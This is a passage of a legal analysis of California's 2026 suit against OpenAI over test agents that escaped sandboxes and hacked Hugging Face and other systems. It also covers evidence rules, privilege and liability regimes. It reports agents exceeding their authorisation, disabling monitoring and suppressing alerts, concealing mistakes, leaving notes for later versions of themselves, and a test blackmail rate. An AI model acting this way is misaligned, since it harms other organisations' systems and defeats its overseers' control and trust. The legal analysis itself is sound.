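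OpenAI might say that "oversight" included automated monitoring. The testing organisation METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on prompts to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). A company could honestly call automated monitoring constant because software can run all night. But an ordinary reader might imagine a person watching, and the UCL is concerned with what that reader would probably think.

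OpenAI could also argue that people buy ChatGPT for what it does and do not care how OpenAI runs its experiments. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed a UCL suit over Nike's public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Nike said it was taking part in a public debate, and the US Constitution protects that kind of speech more strongly than advertising. The court treated the statements as commercial speech because Nike was describing its own operations to potential customers. Nike settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. OpenAI's public descriptions of its sandboxes seem similar, though a technical paper for other researchers would be harder to treat as commercial speech.

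OpenAI has since made outdated assurances easier to spot. Its September disclosure criteria cover behaviour that "challenges a claim in a published safety assessment", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures, as models evade oversight*. Publishing a report of such behaviour should reduce the risk of misleading people afterwards. But if OpenAI published one and kept repeating the original claim elsewhere, it could hardly claim to be unaware of the conflict.

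The other two grounds do not depend on what OpenAI told anyone. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks another law, and the state claims that OpenAI allowed its agents to access other organisations' systems without authorisation. If the state relies on California's hacking statute for this, it will have to prove that OpenAI knew about the access. The need to prove knowledge is also the main weakness of the suit brought by the nonprofit LASST. California courts have not settled on a single test for "unfair" practices, but a common one weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness.

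### Public nuisance and the lead paint case

To prove a public nuisance, the state must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. An interference is unreasonable if its harm outweighs the social value of the defendant's conduct. It must also affect a whole community or a considerable number of people, and the defendant must have created or helped create it.

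Liability depended on the defendants' knowledge in *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), in which ten California cities and counties sued over lead paint in homes. A state appeals court held three companies liable because, decades earlier, they or their predecessors had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous there. Making and selling the paint, or failing to warn about it, would not have been enough. The court required actual knowledge of the danger but accepted circumstantial evidence of it, including what the paint industry and its trade association knew about lead at the time. It also limited the companies' responsibility to houses built before 1951, because it found too little evidence that they promoted the paint for indoor use after that.

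California's case against OpenAI is stronger than the lead paint case in one way, because OpenAI set up and ran the tests itself, whereas the paint companies encouraged other people to do something dangerous. The state also has less to prove about knowledge than LASST does. The paint companies did not have to know which children would fall ill. By the same reasoning, the state would only have to prove OpenAI knew that testing hacking agents in that environment endangered other people's computers, not that it knew a break-in was under way.

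According to the complaint, OpenAI has been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. These warnings are weaker evidence than they sound, because warning that criminals may use AI to attack computers is different from knowing that OpenAI's own tests could do so. What OpenAI's staff saw in May and June is much closer to the paint companies' knowledge. In response, OpenAI could cite Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who said the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented to us" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). His remark would help OpenAI if the state had to prove knowledge of a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents, but the state probably only has to prove knowledge of the general danger.

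The state may find it harder to show that the break-ins interfered with a public right. OpenAI could argue that each one injured a particular organisation, which can bring its own claim. The complaint alleges that the agents attacked things many people depend on, such as government systems holding health information and databases of code used in many applications. It adds that any service connected to the internet could be at risk next time. Some judges would find that argument too broad. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, partly because it feared that the claim would have no clear limit. California's courts do not have to follow that decision, and they have been more willing to extend nuisance law, as in *ConAgra*.

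A nuisance must also be something a court can end. Lead paint was still on the walls when the California cities and counties sued, but the attack on Hugging Face was over by 13 July. Bonta must therefore show that OpenAI's testing is still dangerous. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI says it is strengthening its controls on agents and building more isolated test environments. A judge would need evidence of how well the new environments work, and outsiders do not yet have it.

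When the court weighs harm against social value, OpenAI could point to the benefits of AI, which the state acknowledges in its complaint. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. But the state is asking the court to weigh the harm against only the value of unsafe testing. If OpenAI could have learned the same things from properly isolated tests, the unsafe tests had no added benefit except saving time and money.

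### The disclosures behind the complaint

KPBS reported that the state built much of its case from OpenAI's own disclosures. The table lists the main ones and their dates.

| Disclosure | Date | What the state offers it to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks | Over nearly a decade | OpenAI knew of the danger |
| Accounts of the Hugging Face breach | July and August 2026 | Agents escaped, and OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs |
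| Voluntary reports of misaligned behaviour | From 16 September 2026 | Models disobey instructions and conceal mistakes |
| Access to Australian government websites | By 23 September 2026 | The breach was not an isolated case |
| Escape during a training run | By 25 September 2026 | OpenAI could detect an escape without stopping it promptly |
| Agents inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | Early October 2026 | Assurances about oversight were misleading |
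| Research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise | Early November 2026 | The danger is likely to grow |
| Statement to the Attorney General's office about more than 80 losses of control | Shortly before 16 November 2026 | The known attacks may be only a small part of the problem |

Only the warnings about cyberattacks clearly predate the breach, although the August account describes what staff saw before it. The October and November disclosures are better evidence that a court order is needed now than that earlier assurances were misleading. For example, the finding that agents could disable monitoring shows that an earlier assurance was misleading only if the state can prove that agents could already do this when OpenAI gave the assurance.

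The Associated Press reports that the complaint uses the November research finding to show a future danger. OpenAI could present the same finding as evidence that supervision is a scientific problem no company has solved, and that OpenAI told the public so.

The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. The warning may persuade a judge that the subject is serious, but it is a prediction about AI in general and is weak evidence of whether a particular sandbox was secure in July.

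### What the state wants

Bonta is asking for an order against further unfair competition, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK. Under the nuisance claim, he is asking the court to order OpenAI to end the danger.

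KPBS described part of this as "monetary damages", but the complaint's title mentions only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief, and the UCL does not provide for damages. Hugging Face would therefore probably receive little if the state won. Restitution returns money that a defendant took from people, and Hugging Face's losses were mostly the cost of responding to the attack. A ChatGPT subscriber who paid because of a misleading assurance would be a better candidate for restitution.

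The size of the penalties depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. The suit names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each, the total would be

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

which would hardly trouble a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted every person who received a misleading assurance, and there were a million of them (an invented figure), the maximum would be $5 billion. California courts have used something like the second method. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each communication that counted as a violation. The deception claim could thus cost OpenAI far more than the break-ins themselves, although a judge can set penalties below the maximum and must consider how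 serious the misconduct was.

### Whether a shared problem is an excuse

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to target one company for a problem every major laboratory has found, KPBS reported. He added that OpenAI had published reports, notified organisations and strengthened safeguards since the breach.

There is good evidence that other developers share the problem. KPBS noted that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked into places they should not have. But this does not answer the deception claim. If OpenAI told the public that its tests were under constant oversight, whether that statement was misleading does not depend on what happened at other companies. An unqualified assurance looks worse if every laboratory knew of the problem, because OpenAI then had more reason to qualify it. OpenAI might reply that the assurance could not have deceived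 anybody because the problem was so well known. That may be true of people who follow AI closely, but most of the publicity came after the breach, and an ordinary subscriber had little reason to know about the problem in June.

The reply could also help the state prove knowledge for its nuisance claim, as the paint industry's shared knowledge did in *ConAgra*. The three paint companies in that case could not escape liability by blaming one another either. But Pusateri did not say when the other laboratories had identified the challenge, and several found their own incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its breach. His statement is therefore good evidence that the danger was widely known by November, but much weaker evidence that it was widely known in early July.

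The reply is stronger as an objection to suing only one company. An order against OpenAI might leave its competitors free to run cheaper and riskier tests, and the companies' White House agreement on developing AI responsibly is not binding. OpenAI says it wants practical standards for the whole industry. The objection is a reasonable argument for regulation, or for suing other developers too. It isn't normally a defence, because an attorney general may choose which offenders to pursue first, and the state says OpenAI's record includes both specific assurances and warnings it ignored or missed.

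### The suit against five developers

On 12 November, four days before California sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies under the UCL. They want an injunction and no money. They asked for a halt to further AI development, according to Sostav, a Russian trade publication summarising a report by MediaPost. That is far more than California wants, since its complaint says AI can bring great benefits if companies develop it safely.

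California's suit relies on reassuring company statements that the state says were misleading, while the four organisations' suit relies on alarming ones that they say were true. The organisations quote a 2015 post in which OpenAI's Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. They also cite an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly".

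These quotations are poor evidence of deception, because a company that says its technology might destroy humanity has disclosed the danger. They fit a claim that the companies are acting unfairly by continuing despite what they know, but they are very general. Altman's post, written 11 years before the Hugging Face breach, does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew a sandbox was weak. The incidents named in the complaint's opening paragraph would be more useful, but they all involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the organisations will need other evidence against Google, Meta and SpaceX.

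Unlike the Attorney General, the four organisations must also show an injury of their own. If they rely on diverted staff time, as LASST does, they would have to connect that loss to each defendant. A judge might hesitate to halt a whole industry's research in a case between nine or so private parties, and might leave that decision to the legislature. No court has tested the organisations' allegations.

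### The Federal Trade Commission

On 30 September 2026, Reuters reported that an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The FTC may close an inquiry without taking action, and opening one does not amount to an accusation.

Federal law prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices, so the FTC would look at many of the same statements as California. It does not have to prove intent to deceive. To call a practice unfair, the agency must show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. It usually can't collect civil penalties for a first violation of this general prohibition, so California's penalty of $2,500 per violation is the greater financial threat.

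Speaking about responsibility for agents at an event in Austin on 25 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to the consultant Brinsa (2026) in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*. Ferguson argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does so, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when companies had claimed a system was out of human control, records later showed that it had done what it was told.

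That last claim does not fit the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI told its agents to attack a simulated target, and many of them recognised in their written reasoning that they were going beyond it. But Ferguson's conclusion does not depend on that claim, because a company can be responsible for giving an agent dangerous abilities and a route to the internet even if the agent then ignores its instructions. California takes the same view in its complaint, which dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction.

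Ferguson's position does not make developers liable for everything their models do. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a writing service that could generate fake reviews. Brinsa says Ferguson would hold such a tool's provider responsible only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use the tool to break the law. On the same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. A developer that ran its own tests and made specific promises about them looks more like DoNotPay than Rytr.

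Ferguson also suggested that the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches might extend to AI developers. This could make slow reporting a violation in its own right, which would matter in cases like the Australian Medicare portal. His remarks are not law, and the agency has not yet applied this idea to an AI incident.

### Warnings to investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public have a strong reason to be frank about risk. They must first file a registration statement, which for most US companies is Form S-1. Investors can sue over a significant false statement or omission in it without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Lawyers therefore list everything that might go wrong, because an investor who loses money after reading an accurate warning will struggle to claim deception.

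Anthropic amended its S-1 on 10 November 2026. The four organisations' complaint quotes the filing's warning about "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident", which the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover. In September, Kovacs reported Anthropic's separate warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. For investors, this second warning means that lawsuits could cost the company an unpredictable amount. It is not an admission of liability, and a court would not treat it as an opinion on the law.

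Such warnings protect a company only against the people they are meant for. Hugging Face did not accept the risk of an attack just because an AI company had described one to shareholders, and the Philadelphia police did not consent to a false tip. A plaintiff outside the company can use an investor warning as evidence that management had considered a risk. This evidence is usually weak, because lawyers list remote dangers alongside likely ones, and a warning about catastrophe does not show that anyone expected a particular break-in.

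A warning can mislead investors if it says something might happen when it already has. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had not changed its general security warnings after discovering a privacy flaw in its social network Google+. An AI developer that told investors its agents "could" enter other companies' systems, when it knew they already had, would risk a similar suit. Anthropic reduced that risk by publicly disclosing its four break-ins before it amended its filing in November.

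The most damaging document for a developer might be an investor warning that contradicts its advertising. If a company told shareholders that its controls might fail and, in the same month, told customers that its models were under constant oversight, California could use the warning to show what the company knew when it reassured customers.

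## Whether reports can be used in court, and whether that discourages them

Before a jury sees a developer's report, a judge has to admit it as evidence. The main obstacle is the rule against hearsay, which excludes a statement made outside court if a party offers it to prove what it says. Courts distrust such statements because nobody can cross-examine the person who made them. California and LASST both sued OpenAI in state court, where the California Evidence Code applies. Federal courts use the Federal Rules of Evidence, which are similar but differ in a few ways that matter here.

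### A system card from before the harm

Suppose a company that one of Anthropic's models hacked in 2026 sues Anthropic and offers the Claude Opus 4 system card from May 2025 as evidence. Hearsay would be a minor problem, because section 1220 of the California Evidence Code and federal Rule 801(d)(2) both let a party use its opponent's own statements against it. Courts usually exclude hearsay because the opposing party can't cross-examine the person who made the statement, and Anthropic could hardly raise that objection to its own statement.

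The plaintiff could also offer the card only to show what Anthropic had been told by May 2025. The card would not then be hearsay, because it would be offered for its effect on the reader rather than for its accuracy. Offering the card this way helps with the passages reporting Apollo's tests, which are Apollo's statements rather than Anthropic's. It would also allow a plaintiff suing OpenAI to use Anthropic's card as evidence of what a competent developer should have known.

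The card must also be relevant. Courts generally admit evidence of earlier accidents only if they were "substantially similar" to the one in dispute, but how similar they must be depends on what the plaintiff wants to prove. In *Laird v. T. W. Mather* (1958), the California Supreme Court relaxed this requirement for accidents used to show that the defendant had notice of a danger. The earlier accident only has to be one that would have drawn the defendant's attention to the danger.

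The escapes that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June should easily pass that test in a case about the July breach. But if the plaintiff wanted to use them to prove that the July test environment was itself unsafe, OpenAI could object that the agents got out through a different flaw. Anthropic's January break-in might help to show that such tests are dangerous, but not that Anthropic knew this in April, because it discovered the break-in months later.

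A constructed test is further removed from a real accident. Judges can exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. The 84 percent blackmail rate is an obvious candidate for exclusion because it has little to do with hacking and jurors might remember only that figure.

### A developer's report from after the harm

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August is also a party's own statement, so a plaintiff can use it against OpenAI. But OpenAI can't simply use the same report to prove that its staff behaved sensibly, because the hearsay rule still applies when a party offers its own statement. It would have to call the staff as witnesses and let the plaintiff question them.

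OpenAI has some protection against selective quotation, because when a plaintiff reads out part of a document, the defendant may introduce the other parts on the same subject. If a lawyer quoted OpenAI's concession about "early signals", OpenAI's lawyer would probably read out the passage about responders closing the agents' route to the internet.

Messages between employees are harder to use in California state court than in federal court. The federal rule covers anything employees said about their work while they held the job. California's section 1222 applies only if the company had authorised the person to speak for it, so the person usually has to be fairly senior. An on-call engineer's message of 27 June might not be admissible in a San Francisco state court to prove that agents had taken over a server. It would still be admissible to show that the engineer knew of the danger, which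 is what a plaintiff most needs. An incident ticket could also qualify as a business record if staff filled it in routinely at the time.

In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), the California Supreme Court held that images and data from an automated traffic camera were not hearsay, because only a person can make a hearsay statement. By that reasoning, a message in which an agent wrote that it was exceeding its authorisation is not hearsay either. The plaintiff must still show that the record is genuine, and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge that by pointing to the faked entries in some of the Hugging Face transcripts.

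### An outside investigator's report

The METR report by Wijk and colleagues is the hardest of the three documents to admit. Its authors are not parties to the lawsuits, so their conclusions are hearsay if a plaintiff offers them as true. The plaintiff would ordinarily solve this by calling one of the authors to testify. Hiring a different expert to repeat their findings would not work well in California, where *People v. Sanchez* (2016) prevents experts from presenting someone else's account of the facts of a case as true unless other evidence establishes those facts.

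In replying to California's suit, OpenAI said that it had commissioned and published a separate independent report, according to The Vanguard USA. A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI had adopted the report as its own, but the statement is weak evidence of that because "independent" implies that the conclusions are somebody else's. The statement is more useful as proof that OpenAI had read the conclusions, which could matter in a case about a later incident.

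Calling an author to testify would not solve every problem, because many of the report's findings on motive rest on GPT-5.6 Sol's classifications, which the authors had little time to check. Proposed federal Rule 707, released for public comment in August 2025, would require machine-generated conclusions to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony even when no expert presents them. With or without the new rule, a judge might let Wijk describe the transcripts he had read himself but exclude the report's percentages.

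Reports by public bodies can be easier to admit. In civil cases, Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8) allows the factual findings of a legally authorised investigation unless they seem untrustworthy. AISI is a foreign agency that was partly investigating its own mistakes, so a defendant would have grounds to object.

### Repairs made afterwards

Federal Rule 407 and section 1151 of the California code stop a plaintiff from using later repairs to prove fault. If a shopkeeper fits a handrail after a customer falls, the customer can't offer the handrail as proof that the stairs had been carelessly maintained. Without this protection, people might hesitate to make things safer. The rules would also exclude evidence of OpenAI's new monitoring and its more isolated test environments if a plaintiff offered it to prove negligence.

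An investigation usually does not count as a remedial measure under Rule 407. In *In re Aircrash in Bali* (1989), a case about a 1974 Pan American crash, the Ninth Circuit held that the rule did not exclude a report written after the accident, because it covers only the measures themselves and not the first steps toward finding out whether any are needed. By that reasoning, OpenAI's chronology of May and June is admissible, but the list of improvements that follows it is not.

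Some sentences combine a finding about the past with a later repair. For example, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would have given warning before the breach, and a jury can't understand that finding without hearing about the repair. A judge might allow a reworded version, such as that monitoring of a kind OpenAI already used elsewhere would have given earlier warning. Anthropic's statement that certain precautions "could have prevented" its break-ins is easier to admit, because it describes what was missing and not what the company later installed.

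The exclusion also has limits. If the developer denies that a precaution was possible, a plaintiff may use a later repair to show that it was. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that section 1151 does not apply to strict product liability, under which a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was careful. After a vehicle plunged into a canyon, the manufacturer switched from aluminium to iron for the gearbox that the plaintiff blamed. The court let the jury hear about the change, reasoning that a mass producer would not risk more lawsuits by leaving a product dangerous just to keep evidence out of one case. Since 1997, the federal rule has excluded evidence of repairs in product cases as well, so a person injured by a released AI product might prefer a state court.

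### Commissioned reports and privilege

Even if evidence is admissible, a plaintiff must obtain it before using it. In a lawsuit, companies must normally give the other side relevant documents, a process called discovery, but they may withhold privileged ones. These include confidential communications with lawyers for legal advice, and much of what lawyers and their consultants prepare for litigation.

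OpenAI's best claim to privilege concerns the work CrowdStrike did for OpenAI's lawyers. A case against the bank Capital One shows how such a claim can fail. In 2019 a hacker copied the data of about 100 million Americans from the bank, and its law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. When customers sued, the bank refused to give them Mandiant's report.

In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on the bank's data breach. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work before the breach, and first paid for the investigation from money set aside for business needs. It also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report even if a lawsuit had been unlikely.

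A plaintiff would therefore want to know whether OpenAI used CrowdStrike's findings to repair its network or to write its public report. OpenAI may have a better chance of keeping the findings confidential in state court. California's Supreme Court held in *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009) that attorney-client privilege depends on the dominant purpose of the relationship, and that a judge generally can't read a document to decide whether it is privileged. But privilege never covers the underlying facts. The incident ticket from 27 June existed before any lawyer investigated the breach, and sending it to a lawyer later does not make it privileged.

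Some companies have asked for a broader privilege covering their honest self-criticism. California's courts can't create one because the legislature has reserved that power. A state appeals court applied that rule in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), when an employer tried to withhold assessments of its equal-opportunity record from an employee who was suing it. Being candid would not by itself protect OpenAI's separate review of how staff handled the early warnings. This gives companies a reason to put lawyers in charge of such reviews, which probably makes the results less likely to be published.

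### What the states have demanded

In a letter to Sam Altman dated 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts in other states asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, including those on any internal investigation of the breach, earlier intrusions by its agents, and complaints or recommendations about safeguards in testing. They warned of "spoliation sanctions", penalties for losing or destroying evidence. They also asked OpenAI to stop conducting hacking tests of this kind until it could show that it ran them safely.

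The letter was not a court order, but a company has a duty to preserve evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. After 3 August, OpenAI would have struggled to deny that it expected one. The duty matters more than usual here because OpenAI had run tens of thousands of agents, whose transcripts take up a lot of storage and might otherwise be deleted on a schedule.

The states had little direct evidence. They quoted Reuters' reports that one agent had left notes apparently meant for later versions of itself, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. A news report of what unnamed people said is hearsay, so the states would need the notes themselves or a witness who had seen them.

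Alabama went further on 20 August by issuing a subpoena. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reported that OpenAI had until 14 September to answer the subpoena's 16 requests. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) asks for everything about OpenAI's discovery of the intrusion, the safety measures in place during the test, and any losses suffered. If OpenAI claims privilege for a document, it must list the document's date, author and recipients, and the reason for the claim. That list would show how widely CrowdStrike's work had circulated, and wide circulation was one of the facts that counted against Capital One.

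One of Alabama's requests could discourage openness inside OpenAI. The state told the company to name every employee who has ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. Those employees would be excellent witnesses to what the company knew. But an engineer who expects to be named in a state investigation after raising a safety concern may keep quiet or complain only in person. Alabama had also signed the August letter, which told OpenAI not to punish staff for protected whistleblowing. The request would discourage staff less if the state first asked for the complaints without the names.

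California served its own subpoena around the end of September. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information about the incident, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In its lawsuit, the state calls the company's answers inadequate. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, reported that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company chooses what to explain in a briefing, and investigators use documents to check what it says. The press had reported no ruling on the dispute by 4 December.

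The lawsuit gives California stronger tools, including sworn questioning of OpenAI's staff. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, thought discovery might produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could prevent that.

Documents that a party files with the court often become public, but giving them to the other side does not by itself make them public. On 3 December, a federal judge in California refused OpenAI's request to keep most of a mass shooter's conversations with ChatGPT under seal, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The suits accuse OpenAI of closing the shooter's account without alerting the police before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The judge let OpenAI conceal only one name and instructions for making explosives or other weapons. That case does not involve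 escaped agents, and a state judge will apply California's rules on sealing. Still, a company that refuses to publish an incident report can't count on the court to keep the facts secret.

### Does liability discourage candour?

Allowing reports to be used in court could discourage companies from writing them frankly, because a company's lawyers will advise it to write less if a plaintiff can use the report against it. Rane similarly argues that developers have little incentive to test for harms they might later be blamed for.

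The events of 2026 only partly support this, and liability may affect what a report covers more than whether it is published. OpenAI published its technical report 23 days after the states' preservation letter and six days after Alabama issued its subpoena, so the threat of litigation did not stop it. But the report left out how staff had handled the warnings, and OpenAI also excluded that subject from the METR team's remit. The report may have omitted it because OpenAI's internal review was unfinished, though both decisions are what one would expect from a company worried about being sued.

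Other industries have tried to protect people who report safety problems, usually by keeping certain documents out of civil cases.

| Report | What the law keeps out of a civil case | What an injured person can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board | The board's report, including its finding on the probable cause | Investigators' factual reports, wreckage and witnesses |
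| Medical device report by a manufacturer | Nothing automatically, though the manufacturer may deny that it is an admission | The report itself, often to show notice |
| Medical device report by a hospital | The report, unless whoever made it knew it was false | Patient records and witnesses |
| Analysis a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation | The analysis | Patient records and witnesses |

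The aviation rule, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), bars any use of the board's report in a suit for damages over the accident. Crash victims lose little by this, because the board is an independent agency and they can still use its investigators' factual reports. Pilots have a separate incentive to be candid. If they report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their licence, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. An injured passenger can still sue them.

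Makers of medical devices get much less protection. They must tell the Food and Drug Administration, usually within 30 days, when a device may have caused a death or serious injury. Under 21 CFR 803.16, sending the report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm. The agency publishes many of these reports, and plaintiffs regularly use them to show that a manufacturer had notice of a problem. Manufacturers report because the law requires it, although some report late or not at all.

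California's SB 53 makes incident reports confidential but not privileged, so a plaintiff could apparently still demand the developer's own copy.

A 2005 US federal law also keeps hospitals' assessments of their mistakes out of most lawsuits if they send them to a patient safety organisation. Original records, such as a patient's chart, don't gain this protection by being sent there.

The best evidence against the argument about candour comes from the University of Michigan's hospitals. In 2001, they began looking for their own errors, telling patients about them and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Patients could still sue. A 2010 study by Kachalia and colleagues in *Annals of Internal Medicine* compared the periods before and after the programme began. New claims fell 36 percent, from 7.03 to 4.52 a month for every 100,000 patient visits and other encounters. Lawsuits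 fell 65 percent, from 2.13 to 0.75, and the hospitals' spending on compensation and legal costs also fell.

The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period, so the programme may not account for the whole decline. The study does show that a large institution can admit its mistakes without attracting a large number of lawsuits. However, the institution made its admissions privately to patients it already knew, and paid them. A developer that only publishes a blog post about an unnamed victim does neither. To get similar results, it would have to tell each affected organisation promptly and offer to pay for the clean-up.

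### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Some legislators have proposed giving developers legal protection in return for openness. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) examined two bills. One of them, the federal RISE Act, would protect developers from claims over errors their products make when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use them. The professional would be responsible for the error instead. To qualify, developers would have to publish detailed documentation, including known failure modes, and they would lose the protection if they were reckless or fraudulent.

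California's SB 813, as it stood in May 2025, relied on private auditors licensed by the Attorney General. A developer that passed an audit would gain a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Haykel warned that auditors might be lenient to win developers' business, and that the Attorney General might lack the expertise to notice. An audit could also become outdated within weeks as models improved.

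Neither bill fits the 2026 break-ins well. The harm to Hugging Face did not come from a professional's use of a product, and the cost of responding to an attack is arguably not property damage. The bills are better understood as tests of the principle.

The main objection to the RISE Act is that victims would lose legal claims in exchange for the disclosure. Haykel pointed out that transparency also helps after an accident, because courts can measure a developer's conduct against published design choices and safety methods. Under the Act, an injured patient could read about a product's failure modes but have no claim against its developer in which to use that information. Haykel suggested instead that if an agent caused harm by departing from published reliability methods or industry best practice, courts should presume the developer liable unless it proved otherwise.

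A milder option, used in aviation, would let victims sue but keep the developer's report out of the trial. In the Hugging Face case, that would exclude the main public source on what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June. A plaintiff could try to prove the same facts from logs and messages, but would need to know that it had a claim and have the money for a long fight over discovery. The rule works in aviation because a government board has the power to collect the evidence itself. AI has no equivalent board, so copying the rule now would keep developers' accounts out of court without providing another source of evidence.

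Even a law that kept only near-miss reports out of court could weaken later victims' cases. Nobody would lose an existing claim, since a near miss hurts no one, but the report is often the best evidence that the developer had notice of the danger when a later incident does hurt someone. Excluding reports of escapes that harmed nobody would have removed the most important part of the case against OpenAI over the July incident. Protection from regulatory penalties, like that for pilots, would give developers a reason to report near misses without taking evidence away from later victims.

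### The legal risk of silence

Developers already have legal reasons to disclose. SB 53's penalties apply to missing reports and to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that keeps promising secure testing after learning of an escape also risks a deception claim like California's.

A developer also cannot count on waiting until it is too late for the victim to sue. In California, the time limit for many claims starts only when the victim discovers the harm or has reason to suspect it, and concealing a claim can extend the limit. Deliberate concealment can also support punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant.

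Hiding an incident from investigators can be a crime. In 2016, hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach at the company. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, kept the theft from the commission and arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and have them sign nondisclosure agreements. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony. In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of giving investigators too little information. That allegation is much less serious, and OpenAI denies it.

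Good records can also help the defence. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy says companies should document how they control the risk of an AI system behaving unexpectedly, because jurors may treat such conduct as foreseeable. If OpenAI's staff had good reasons for resuming the tests on 7 July, a note written that day would persuade a jury far more easily than an explanation written after the breach.

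## Liability rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) contains a rule much like the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan proposed for American courts. A court must presume that a product was defective if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, although the manufacturer may try to prove otherwise. Claimants do not have to show that the manufacturer was at fault, so a developer's report matters mainly as evidence of how its product behaves, and much less as evidence of what its staff knew.

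### A claim under the EU directive

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software was a product. According to the new directive's preamble, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, which the EU corrected in May.)

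Suppose that an agent released in January 2027 deletes a retired teacher's family photographs while tidying her laptop. She would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Only human beings have a right to compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work
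- destruction or corruption of data that the owner did not use for work.

The teacher could recover the cost of restoring her photographs, but she would have no material loss if she had a free backup. The developer could not use a contract term to exclude its liability, and it could not pay her less because another company was also to blame. It could pay less if she had been careless herself.

Someone harmed by a chatbot's advice might have a harder case. The preamble excludes "information" from the definition of a product, and a developer could argue that an answer is information, like the text of an e-book. The claimant would reply that the defective product is the system that produced the answer. The claimant's argument seems stronger, because an AI system is expressly a product and a chatbot's function is to produce answers, but a court will have to decide.

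Models already on sale, such as GPT-6 Astra, would normally stay under the older rules. But if a developer substantially modifies one after 8 December, the modified model counts as a new product.

### What a report can prove

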